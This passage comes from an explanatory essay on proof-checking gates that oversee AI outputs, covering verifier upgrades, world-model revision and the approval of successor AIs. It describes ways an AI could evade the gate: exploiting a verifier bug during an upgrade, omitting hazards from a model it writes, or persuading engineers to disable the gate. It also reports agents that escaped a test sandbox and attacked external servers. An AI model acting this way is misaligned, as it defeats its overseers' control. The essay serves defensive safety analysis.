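All of this is possible only if someone has kept the certificates. Provers in the HOL family can save memory by discarding the steps of a proof once they have the theorem. Milawa stores its proofs in full, and those for all eleven levels take up 8.4 GB. Davis's complete rechecks took between 19 hours and 13 days, depending on the computer and the Lisp system. A gate that had been approving actions for years might have far more to recheck, and its operators would have to decide which approvals to suspend in the meantime.

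### When the AI proposes a change to its own gate

People will probably want AI systems to help improve verifiers. Ammann writes that today's proof infrastructure "was designed for humans", and ARIA plans to rebuild it for AI agents, whose proofs may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. AI systems already write a lot of software, so an AI behind a gate may well propose a faster verifier for that gate. The gate's operators could forbid such changes, allow only those with a proof of faithfulness, or leave the decision to people.

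Forbidding verifier upgrades satisfies the condition that no approved output alters the gate. It also restricts the AI less than one might expect, because anything a faithful new verifier would accept has a proof that the old one accepts. The AI can use any shortcuts in private and then submit the expanded proof. But the expanded proof can require a prohibitive amount of time or memory. Someone who can wait three minutes for a proof at Level 11 may not be able to wait nearly nine hours at Level 2, and at Level 1 the proof may not fit on the computer.

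If the gate allows faithful changes, people can keep their argument for its safety with a small adjustment. An approved output may no longer come with a detailed proof in T, but such a proof exists, so the output is still safe if T is sound. The danger is that a mistake can become permanent. A false certificate for a valve leads to one bad action, but a false proof of faithfulness can install a verifier that accepts every later proposal. An AI that had found a bug in the current verifier would therefore gain most by exploiting it during an upgrade.

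Proofs about the verifier should therefore meet a higher standard than proofs about valves. The gate could require a translator and approval from several independent checkers. It could also use the old verifier to recheck a random sample of translated proofs. Sampling is good at finding frequent errors but is likely to miss an AI that cheats rarely. If the AI exploits a flaw in one certificate out of 10,000 and the old verifier rechecks 1% of them, the false one has a 99% chance of going unnoticed.

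A proof of faithfulness also doesn't show whether a new verifier will still accept the ordinary proofs operators need, or how long it will take. Davis and Myreen remark that it would be perfectly safe, though useless, to install a checker that accepts no proofs. A gate with such a checker would always carry out its fallback policy, and it could not switch back to the old checker unless someone had already proved the claim needed for that. Operators should therefore test a new verifier for both acceptance and speed.

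A program can also do harm while checking proofs correctly, for example by sending confidential data to another computer. Milawa guards against this by requiring every new checker to be a function defined in its logic. Such functions cannot print anything, so a new checker cannot make Milawa announce a theorem that nobody has proved. Milawa also requires a proof that each new checker always finishes, though a checker could still take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

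Leaving the decision to people is the only one of these rules that allows a move to a truly stronger theory, and it is usually necessary for repairs. It works less well when the AI makes many proposals or the code is long. Careful readers missed bugs even in Milawa's short kernel, so human review can guarantee little. The AI's explanation of its proposal may also mislead reviewers, since no certificate shows that the explanation is honest.

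The best policy is probably a different rule for each kind of change. The gate can approve faster checkers itself if each comes with a translator and passes the extra checks. People should decide on repairs and stronger theories, using evidence that doesn't depend on the old verifier. The AI should not be able to change the switching rule, because every later approval of a new verifier depends on it.

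## What happens when the world model is revised?

A certificate shows that an output is safe if the world behaves as the world model describes. If people revise the model, the old proof is still mathematically valid, but it assumes a description of the world that they no longer accept.

The water tank's certificate, "the level is at most 95", relied on the water rising by at most 5 per step. If engineers learn that the pump can raise the level by 8, the claim fails the one-step check, because the controller allows inflow at 90 and the water can then reach 98. The tank is still safe, and the claim "the level is at most 98" passes. If the pump can raise the level by 12, the water can reach 102 and overflow, so no claim will pass until someone changes the controller.

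Sometimes a program can update a model and its proof together. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes several such updates. In one, the proof that a car avoids an obstacle depends on keeping a distance greater than v²/2B, where v is speed and B is braking power. When engineers measure B, the update puts the measured value into both the model and the proof. The car in the earlier example, which could stop in 40 metres, would need 50 if a wet road reduced B from 5 to 4. The updated proof is as rigorous as the old one, but it doesn't show that B will be 4 on tomorrow's road.

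### Narrowing a set of models

If an output is proved safe in every model in a set, the guarantee still holds when evidence rules out some of those models, because the proof already covers the ones that remain.

Suppose a contractor fitted one of three pipes to the tank, and nobody knows which. The pipes deliver exactly 2, 3 and 5 per step. A gate that checks each step must allow for all three, so it opens the valve only at levels up to 95. After one step with the valve open, the water has risen by 3. Only the second pipe fits, so the gate can now open the valve at levels up to 97. Its earlier approvals were also sound, because they allowed for all three pipes.

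Fulton and Platzer's learning system takes only actions that are safe in every model its observations haven't contradicted, and it can choose actions that help to tell the models apart. In a simulation of cruise control with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, it had 204 fewer crashes over 1,000 training episodes than an earlier method. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system always stays safe if one of the models it starts with is accurate.

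That condition fails if the water in the tank rises by 6, because none of the three models fits and the gate discards them all. The gate's rule allows any action that is safe in every remaining model. With no models left, every action satisfies the rule, so a gate that applied it literally would approve anything, much as an inconsistent theory proves everything. The gate should instead treat an empty set of models as an alarm and switch to its fallback policy.

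A wrong model that happens to fit the evidence is harder to notice. Suppose the pipe delivers 3 on dry days and 5 after heavy rain, which none of the three models describes. Correct evidence from a dry week leads the gate to keep only the model with 3, so it opens the valve at 97. Then it rains heavily, and the water reaches 102. Under the original set of models, the gate would have stopped at 95 and the tank would not have overflowed.

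Starting with a larger set of models makes this less likely, but it also blocks more actions. Fulton and Platzer have to assume that at least one action is always safe in all the remaining models. If the set included a model of every conceivable pipe, the valve could never open.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a world model's assumptions may hold only part of the time. They suggest monitoring the running AI for signs that the model is inaccurate, so that the backup system can take over. In their self-driving example, the monitors check whether the car is still in the conditions it was designed for, and are meant to hand over control before it leaves those conditions.

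The proposal to approve an AI only for a limited time also helps with revision, because each new approval can use the latest model. If the gate approves a controller for a year and the model turns out to be wrong in March, someone has to remember to withdraw the approval. A one-day approval would expire by itself, and the next would require a certificate in the revised model, although someone would still have to notice the mistake first.

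Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, show how a monitor can test a whole set of models at once. In their example, an agent moves left or right along a row of cells. In the models, each move has a 65% to 85% chance of going the intended way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%.

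The monitor works like a gambler betting against the models. It starts with a stake of 1. Each time the agent tries to move right, the monitor multiplies the stake by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. If one of the models is correct, the stake changes on average by a factor of at most

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995,

so the gambler cannot expect to make money. In the wind, the average factor is

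0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.065.

If the monitor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance that it ever gives a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long it runs. In the wind, the stake typically reaches 20 after roughly 70 moves to the right. Acting on a false model that many times may not matter in a row of cells, but it could be disastrous in a chemical plant.

A monitor can also track the wrong quantity. If the agent moves left and right equally often, its overall success rate in the wind is 75%, which is in the middle of the range that the models allow, so a monitor that ignored direction would detect nothing wrong. Kurečka and colleagues show that some existing monitors have blind spots of this sort. Their own design can use extra information, such as the agent's position, and in 925 tests across 23 environments this greatly reduced the number of undetected errors.

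No monitor can detect an error that has not yet affected anything it measures. During the dry week, the tank's behavior gave no sign that rain would matter. A monitor that reads the same faulty level sensor as the controller will miss the same errors.

### The gate inside its own model

The world model has to cover all of an AI's relevant effects, and an AI in wide use changes the world around it. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to the cars. A model of such a world may have to include the AI, the gate and later versions of both, so revising it may involve self-reference, which revising the model of a pump does not.

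Engineers can safely include the gate in the world model as a program, and the theory T can prove many facts about what it does, such as "the gate opens the valve only at levels up to 90". The danger comes from the more general assumption that every output with a valid certificate is safe. The engineers believe this, and they might add it to a model of a large water network so that the certificate for one tank can rely on the gate's decisions about the others.

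A certificate is a proof from T and the model's assumptions. If the gate accepts any such proof, the new assumption is a reflection principle for the theory that the gate uses. By Löb's theorem, that theory then proves that every output is safe, and the gate will approve anything. This can happen even if the engineers described every pump and pipe correctly. To avoid the problem, they should add to the model only the particular limits that the gate enforces.

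The AI itself is easier to include, because the model can allow it to propose anything at all. Nobody then has to predict the AI or its later versions, as long as they affect the world only through the gate. Fallenstein and Soares considered what happens when a boundary of this kind fails. Their full equation for the value of an action includes a special outcome, written ∗:

U(o, a) = P(∗) · U∗ + Σ P(o′) · U′(o′, π′(o′))

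The sum covers the ordinary cases, as in the earlier argument about successors. The outcome ∗, whose value is U∗, covers cases where the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down, for example because someone has tampered with the hardware, so that the program no longer determines what happens.

The builders of a gate can allow for failure in the same way. Suppose a certificate shows that the risk of disaster is at most one in a million per day while the AI acts only through the gate. If the AI has a one in 10,000 chance each day of getting around the gate, and the builders assume that this would always lead to disaster, the total risk is about one in 10,000 per day, and a better proof would hardly reduce it.

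The world model has to supply P(∗), which depends on what the AI proposes. A valve setting is unlikely to help the AI get around the gate, but a long report might persuade an engineer to switch the gate off. To bound that risk, people would have to foresee what a smarter AI could achieve with a report, and the Vingean principle suggests they cannot do this in detail.

*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests making the AI prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. This suits problems with a single solution, but most plans have many acceptable versions. For these, Ammann proposes limiting how much information the AI's choice can convey.

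### Who accepts the new model?

A verifier can check whether a proposed model fits the recorded data and whether old certificates still pass, but not whether the model is true of the world, because that claim is not a theorem. Making certificates harder to forge does not help. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) acknowledges that a cryptographic certificate proves only that an action meets the formal condition someone wrote down, which may not capture what safety requires.

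Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, automates part of the decision in a related case, where an untrusted AI proposes changes to a specification. A hospital might require staff to respond to at least 90% of alarms within a set time. If staffing changes and the hospital keeps breaking this rule, monitoring alone cannot show whether the rule is out of date or care has got worse. The AI may propose a new rule, and a fixed program that Lanotte calls the governor decides whether to adopt it.

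The governor keeps the parts of the rule that its designers have protected. It tests the AI's proposal only on evidence gathered after the proposal was made, because the AI could otherwise fit the rule to past data. It also tests the protected cases separately. If staff respond in time to 98% of 900 routine alarms but only 50% of 100 critical ones, the overall rate is 93.2%, which looks acceptable. In Lanotte's experiments, such failures arose because the AI was trying to improve the overall rate, without intending to deceive. The rule in force when an alarm sounded continues to apply to that alarm, so a later change cannot excuse an earlier failure.

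Lanotte proves a limit on how often the governor will wrongly adopt a rule over its lifetime, with "wrongly" judged by the conditions in which the governor collected its evidence. To conclude that the rule will work in future, one has to assume that those conditions will last. Someone also has to judge whether the conditions in which a world model's evidence was collected will last.

Anyone who approves a world model also relies on the people who will revise it later. The approver can't know what the revisions will be, or they would make them now. They have to trust the judgement of better-informed people without knowing what those people will conclude, which is much like Vingean reflection. But this difficulty doesn't come from Löb's theorem, because nobody expects a proof that future engineers will be right. The approver can trust those engineers for ordinary reasons, such as their past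 record and the fact that outsiders can examine their work.

The informal reasoning behind the procrastination paradox can still cause trouble, since it only requires trusting one's successors enough. A regulator might accept a doubtful model, expecting next year's review to correct it, and next year's regulator might do the same. One remedy is to approve a model only if it is good enough to last until the next review, whatever that review concludes.

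As AI systems produce more proofs, these judgements will matter more. In ARIA's revised thesis, Ammann writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". If AI agents write proofs a thousand times faster but people still read assumptions at the same speed, mistakes are most likely to get through in the assumptions. ARIA is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

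### How accurate does a world model have to be?

Some critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal faults in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson expects that, at best, we can get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behavior over short periods.

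Biology seems even harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people requires simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. The claim "the temperature will stay below 50" may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check whether any pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells would let it in. This requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but an overcautious model can still be sound. Ammann accepts that guarantees may cover only short periods, and considers this enough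 if the AI has to pass verification repeatedly and a backup can take over.

Ammann is right that safety doesn't require exact prediction, but even a cautious model has to include everything that matters, and whether it does is an empirical question. Dickson points out that a DNA sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a human cell with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. A check on how viruses enter cells does not cover this. Each time biologists discover another way for a sequence to do harm, they will have to revise the model and recheck the sequences the gate has already approved.

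In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro suggests avoiding most of this modelling by letting a DNA synthesizer make only the sequences on an approved list. A biosafety board might draw up the list, and the gate's safety would then depend on the board's judgement.

A certificate guarantees safety only while the world model holds, and the monitor is there to detect when it stops holding. Another commenter objected that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee, which would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

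### World models that an AI learns

People may not be able to revise models quickly enough by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that learn their own world models and verify them as they learn. One example is a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange wants the model to include a current measure of its reliability in each area, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. The robot would change its behavior only if the change were an improvement in every model that fits its data.

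If the robot finds a corridor blocked, a language model would write a new world model as a program. The verifier would check this program against the specification and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise the program. Delgrange describes the verifier in this design as "no longer an external auditor", because it develops along with the agent.

This removes much of the separation between the AI and the gate. An AI that can rewrite the world model can get a dangerous action approved by leaving out the danger. For example, the shortcut is provably safe in a model without forklifts. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model in training when its programs pass verification, which could reward it for leaving out forklifts. The robot's later experience might reveal the omission, but perhaps only when the robot collides with a forklift.

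*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends separating the world model from the safety filter. The world model would pass its predictions and any doubtful assumptions to the filter, which would accept, change or reject the proposed action using its own assumptions. The paper also warns that better probabilities cannot make up for a missing variable. For example, a robot may estimate very accurately how often people step into its path and still have no way to represent a forklift. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that errors in a world model can persist through updates, so more learning won't necessarily fix the omission.

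Learning from data can nevertheless support strong guarantees while the environment stays the same. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses logs of an environment's past behavior to calculate an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. If the paper's assumptions about the environment are met, the limit holds with high confidence for any AI that acts through the same safety filter. Operators can therefore replace the AI without repeating the calculation, but they may need new logs if the environment changes.

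A gate could let an AI make some revisions without human approval. Adding a model to the set can only make the gate stricter, because every output then has to be safe in one more model. Removing a model makes the gate more permissive, so people should approve removals themselves, using evidence gathered after the AI proposes them. Even additions need some oversight, because an AI could add so many models that no output passes. The gate would then have to rely on a fallback policy, which may not be safe in all the new models either.

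## Can the gate approve new AI systems?

An AI behind a gate might propose a successor as well as actions and better verifiers. Suppose the AI that runs the water tank has designed a more capable AI to take over its job. The engineers could put the new AI into service in three ways:

- **Behind the same gate.** The new AI proposes valve settings, and the existing gate checks each one.
- **With a certificate.** The gate checks one proof that the new AI is safe, and the new AI then operates the valve directly.
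- **With its own gate.** The new AI operates the valve directly, but it contains a verifier and acts only on proposals that this verifier accepts.

### A new AI behind the same gate

The people's argument for trusting a gate doesn't depend on the AI, so it holds no matter who or what wrote a proposal. The engineers can therefore install the new AI without proving anything about how it makes decisions or what it wants. The new AI can then design another, and each successor needs no more proof than the first.

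The engineers do have to make sure that the new AI can affect the world only through the gate. That depends on cables, passwords and network connections, so checking it doesn't require predicting the AI. But a more capable AI may be better at finding a way around the gate.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents based on an unreleased model on hacking exercises in an isolated test environment. As Kang and Kim (2026) recount in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, the agents escaped through the one component with limited internet access, a registry for downloading software. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents combined several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.

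Although that environment was not a proof-checking gate, a gate also needs something to confine the AI. Fallenstein and Soares's equation for the value of an action includes P(∗), the probability that the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down. An estimate of P(∗) for the old AI may be far too low for the new one. The engineers also need the boundary in place before they start training the new AI, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

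### A new AI released with a certificate

If the new AI will operate the valve directly, its certificate has to cover everything it might do in any situation. Testing cannot establish this, and Kang and Kim explain why using two kinds of statement. Suppose a computer can check in finite time whether a given attack on a program works.

- "Some attack works" is a Σ₁ statement (the Σ stands for "some"). One working attack is enough to establish it.
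- "No attack works" is a Π₁ statement (the Π stands for "every"). No list of failed attacks establishes it, however long. Only a proof can.

They compare the escape with OpenAI's release in October 2026 of more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts. In both cases an AI suggested candidates and a computer tested them. "This theorem has a proof" is a Σ₁ statement, so one correct proof settles it. The makers of the test environment needed a Π₁ statement to be true but had only tests to check it.

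Even a very good AI attacker cannot make testing completely reliable. Suppose a testing program has an AI suggest attacks on whatever software it is given, up to a limit that the tester calculates in advance. The tester answers "unsafe" if an attack works and "no attack found" otherwise. The answer "unsafe" is always right, but Kang and Kim prove that the tester answers "no attack found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI is. If there were only finitely many, someone could add a list of them to the tester as exceptions. The corrected tester would then always tell safe software from unsafe, but Alan Turing's theorem on the halting problem implies that no program can do that for all software.

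Testing a system again after each change doesn't solve the problem either. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes a system that changes at every stage while its examiners add one test each time. At stage 50 they test inputs 0 to 50, and the system handles them correctly but fails on every input from 51 onwards. At stage 51 it handles input 51 too, but fails from 52 onwards. It passes every test at every stage, yet it is never safe. This exact pattern is unlikely to arise by accident, but an AI that could predict the tests might produce something like it.

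A single proof can cover infinitely many inputs. As with the learning system discussed earlier, such a proof is feasible for a new AI if a fixed rule, such as closing the valve above 90, enforces the property. If safety depends on the AI's own judgement, the gate faces the problem of Vingean reflection.

### A new AI with its own gate

An AI with its own gate does only what its verifier accepts, so its behavior seems easier to describe. But if both gates accept any valid proof in T, a certificate for the new AI has to establish that whatever T proves to be safe is actually safe. T cannot prove this, because of the Löbian obstacle. The old gate's separation from both AI systems no longer helps, because the proposal is now about the theory that the old gate uses.

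The gate can still approve the new AI if the new verifier uses a theory weaker than T, or a fixed test that T has already proved sufficient. Otherwise, the engineers can require a proof that the new verifier is faithful to the old one and rely on their own belief in T, as they would when upgrading the verifier.

A new gate with a faithful verifier can still be unsafe, because its specification or world model may be wrong. Suppose its verifier is an exact copy of the old one, but in its world model the inflow never exceeds 3. The gate will accept a valid proof that opening the valve at 97 is safe, and the tank may overflow.

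Two correct gates can also cause harm together. If the old AI controls one of the tank's valves and the new AI controls another, each gate may approve opening its own valve in the same step. The tank may then overflow, even though opening either valve alone would have been safe. To prevent this, the gates would have to share their approvals, or each would have to assume that the other valve might be open.

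### No gate can judge every proposal correctly

Two papers from 2026 prove that automatic checking of self-modification has limits. Both consider all possible programs, including ones written to defeat the checker.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* deals with a gate that compares a current program p with a proposed replacement q and must always answer yes or no. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The gate should accept q exactly when q scores higher than p.

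Suppose p scores 0, and let q be the program: "Run the gate on p and q. If it accepts q, output 0. If it rejects q, output 1." (A program can contain a description of itself, as a Gödel machine does.) If the gate accepts q, q scores 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement on p. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Any such gate therefore makes one of these two mistakes.

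The paper shows that several ways of changing the gate don't help:

- **Random decisions.** Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. A computer could work through all the possible coin flips and take the more likely answer, which would give a gate that is always right.
- **Secrecy.** Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an AI to construct q, but q still exists.
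- **Searching.** The gate might only have to pick one improvement from a list of proposals, if there is one. The program that generates the list can include a candidate that behaves badly if the gate picks it and well if it doesn't.

Wrongly accepting q is more serious than wrongly rejecting it, because accepting it installs something worse than promised, while rejecting it only misses an improvement. A gate that accepts only what comes with a valid proof will reject q if its theory is sound, so the theorem shows that such a gate is too strict, not that it is unsafe. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

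A gate that searches for a proof of up to a million lines, and stops if it finds none, will reject q, and q will output 1. A longer proof could show this by going through the gate's whole search step by step, so a gate with a higher limit could accept q. But another program would defeat that gate in the same way.

The theorem also relies on candidates having unlimited time. If the gate runs each candidate for at most a fixed number of steps and checks only the result at that point, it can judge a finite list of candidates perfectly. The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than any candidate is allowed.

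Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a safe system will stay safe after its next change. The change is a fixed procedure that a computer can carry out, which takes any program and returns a modified one. It preserves the safety status of some programs and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Suppose that a program's safety depends only on what the program does, and that the procedure turns programs that behave alike into programs that behave alike. Then no algorithm can tell for every program whether its safety status will stay the same. This follows from Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide a property that depends only on what programs do, unless all programs have it or none do.

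The paper concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a system already known to be safe will remain safe. This doesn't follow from the stated assumptions, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the change deletes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so the prediction is trivial. The theorem still holds in this example, but only because no algorithm can tell which programs were safe to begin with.

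For some other changes the conclusion is correct. Suppose every tank controller displays the text of some program, and the change makes the controller run that program in the background and permanently open the valve if the program ever stops. No general method can determine whether a program will stop, so none can determine whether the new version is safe, even if everyone knows the old one was. But a gate that requires a proof would reject the new version unless somebody proved that the background program never stops.

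Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a permanent guarantee. The tank is a counterexample, because a fixed rule that the AI cannot change can prevent an overflow however much the AI itself changes. This counterexample fails only if the AI is required to be able to change everything. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies when designers restrict the permitted changes in this way, and says that doing so reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement somewhat.

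Another theorem in the paper concerns using one AI to supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some failures, and that one strong enough to catch them will be a self-modifying AI that needs a supervisor too. Adding more supervisors, each checking the one before it, therefore repeats the problem at each level.

This is a good argument against relying on a tower of AI supervisors that keep changing themselves, but it doesn't apply to a proof checker. The weak supervisors in the paper look at a system's behavior on a limited set of inputs, whereas a proof checker checks a proof that covers all inputs. The checker can be a short program that never changes, even if the AI that wrote the proof is far more capable. The tower can therefore end with a fixed checker, although people still have to decide whether to trust it.

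### How risk adds up

Even a gate that is nearly always right may not be good enough if it has to approve many successors. If each change has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 changes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Yudkowsky gave this as a reason for using proofs when he introduced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He didn't want each modification to add a significant, independent chance of catastrophe, though he wasn't aiming for absolute certainty. He therefore considered statistical testing unsuitable for changes that could affect an AI's goals, whereas a proof is as strong as its axioms.

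For example, suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that the axioms of T are false in a way that matters. If they are true, all the proofs are reliable in this respect, so the risk from the axioms is one in 10,000 whether there is one change or a million.

A bug in the verifier is partly like this. If there is a 5% chance that the verifier has a bug an AI could exploit, then the total risk from such bugs is at most 5%, as long as nobody changes the verifier. But the risk accumulates over time, because each new AI gets another chance to find the bug, and a more capable one is more likely to succeed.

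Errors in the world model can add risk at every time step, even if the AI never changes. In the bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, n is the number of time steps, not the number of changes to the AI. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, confidence that it has held for 10,000 steps falls to about 37%. Perfect proofs about each successor would not reduce this risk.

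The total risk can stay small over an endless series of changes if the risk of each change falls quickly enough. Suppose the risk at change n is 0.01/n². Then the total is at most

0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.6%.

By change 100, the permitted risk has fallen to one in a million. To be 95% confident from testing alone that the risk is this low, engineers would need about three million independent, realistic tests without a failure. At change 1,000, they would need about 300 million.

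Repeated approvals can also make a program worse when the gate makes no mistakes by its own standard. *The Self-Improvement Problem* gives an example with a gate that counts how many tasks a program solves within a time limit. Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for any to count. An update makes it solve one task quickly and stop solving another. The count rises from 0 to 1, so the gate approves the update, although the program now solves only nine tasks. After five such updates, the count is 5 and the program solves only five tasks. The paper recommends occasional checks with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

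### Gates that classify proposals statistically

Many safety checks don't use proofs. They look at features of a proposal and estimate whether it is more like the safe examples or the unsafe ones. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a classifier could oversee self-improvement indefinitely. At step n, let

- δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts a proposal if it is unsafe;
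- TPRₙ (the true positive rate) be the chance that it accepts a proposal if it is safe.

Scrivens wants the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk is bounded, and the sum of all the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops improving. The theorem is that a classifier cannot achieve both under the following conditions:

- The permitted risk δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ, for some constant c and some p greater than 1. The schedule 0.01/n² qualifies, with p = 2.
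- Safe and unsafe proposals overlap in the features that the classifier sees. Any range of features that includes a share of the safe proposals also includes a share of the unsafe ones.
- The two groups are not too different, by a standard measure called the Rényi divergence.
- The mix of proposals stays the same over time. (Scrivens gives a version for changing mixtures, with stricter conditions.)

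The proof uses the inequality TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙᵝ, where C is a constant and β is less than 1. TPRₙ must therefore approach zero whenever δₙ does. For risks that shrink like c/nᵖ, one can choose β so that the right-hand side also has a finite sum.

Suppose the classifier gives each proposal a safety score. The scores of safe and unsafe proposals follow bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart. The gate accepts proposals above some threshold, which it has to raise as the permitted risk falls. With a permitted risk of 0.01/n², the best possible classifier does as follows:

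| Step | Permitted chance of accepting an unsafe proposal | Chance of accepting a safe proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.009% |

Even if a safe proposal arrived at every step forever, this gate would accept an average of only about 0.25 safe proposals in total, so it would probably never approve anything.

The theorem does not cover risks that have a finite sum but fall more slowly than it requires, such as 1/(n ln² n). For these risks, a classifier may be able to satisfy both of Scrivens's requirements, but it still approves few changes in any realistic period. For the same bell curves, Scrivens calculates that the best classifier can accept at most about 87 safe proposals over a million steps with a total permitted risk of 1. A sound verifier that recognizes half of the safe proposals would accept 500,000. A total of 1 is also lax, since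 it allows one unsafe approval on average if all the proposals are unsafe.

Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be adequate for a short deployment, such as 100 steps with a generous risk limit. The theorem also doesn't apply if designers restrict the possible changes so that the safe and unsafe ones no longer overlap.

### A verifier that limits the size of each change

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts only small changes to a controller known to be safe. Suppose a robot's path stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and changing the controller's parameters by a distance x moves the path by at most L · x (L is called a Lipschitz constant). If the change is smaller than m/L, the path moves by less than m and the robot cannot hit anything. So the gate only has to check that the new parameters lie inside a ball of radius m/L around the original ones.

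*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests both kinds of gate. It takes its theorems from the companion theory paper, which has the same author, so it isn't independent support for them. In the main experiment, the controller is a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. About 19% of the random changes to a safe controller leave it safe.

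All eighteen classifiers failed. Scrivens trained one of them just once, before the run, and it accepted 37% of the unsafe changes and 42% of the safe ones. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected every change after step 42. A deep network that classified all its training examples correctly still accepted many unsafe changes in the test.

For the ball, m was 0.326 and L was estimated at 44.57, which gives a radius of about 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for simulating the robot.

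The comparison favors the ball verifier, because these 500 changes were about thirty times smaller than the ones the classifiers were tested on. When Scrivens tested the ball verifier on changes of the same size as the classifiers', it accepted none. In its own test, nearly all the changes were small enough to fall within the ball, where every change was safe, so a gate that accepted everything would probably have done just as well. Counting approvals also treats a tiny adjustment and a major redesign as equally useful.

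The experiments also don't test the theorem as directly as Scrivens suggests. Some of the classifiers were given all 240 parameters. Any setting of these is either safe or unsafe, so the two groups don't overlap and the theorem's condition isn't met. Those classifiers failed because the boundary was hard to learn from 1,000 examples. The ball verifier is itself a classifier that looks at one feature, the distance from the original controller. It escapes the theorem because no unsafe settings lie within a certain distance, and because there is a mathematical argument for what that distance is.

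A single ball allows only limited improvement, so Scrivens also tries a chain of them. When the controller has moved some way from the centre, a slower check confirms that it is still safe and measures its new margin, and the gate draws a new ball around it. After ten balls, the robot's performance had improved by about 10%. But in the run Scrivens reports in detail, the distance to the nearest obstacle fell from 0.357 to 0.050, and the balls became much smaller. The best route often passes close to an obstacle, so improving the controller can use up the margin the gate needs.

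In a similar test with a simulated arm and obstacles, the gate made no mistakes in four of five runs but accepted six unsafe changes out of 400 in the other, which a sound verifier cannot do. L was probably too low, because Scrivens had estimated it from samples. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also calculates L from the controller's equations, which gives smaller balls.

Scrivens then applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and trained about 1.3 million additional parameters. The ball covered 158 of 200 training steps, so the slower safety check had to run only 42 times, and the model passed every time. But this check used only ten prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In another run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and did not fully pass at the end. The ball can preserve only what the slower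 check measures, and passing ten prompts is weak evidence that a language model is safe. L was again an estimate. The theory paper gives a formula for a proven value, but for a model of about this size, that value makes the ball large enough for only about two training steps.

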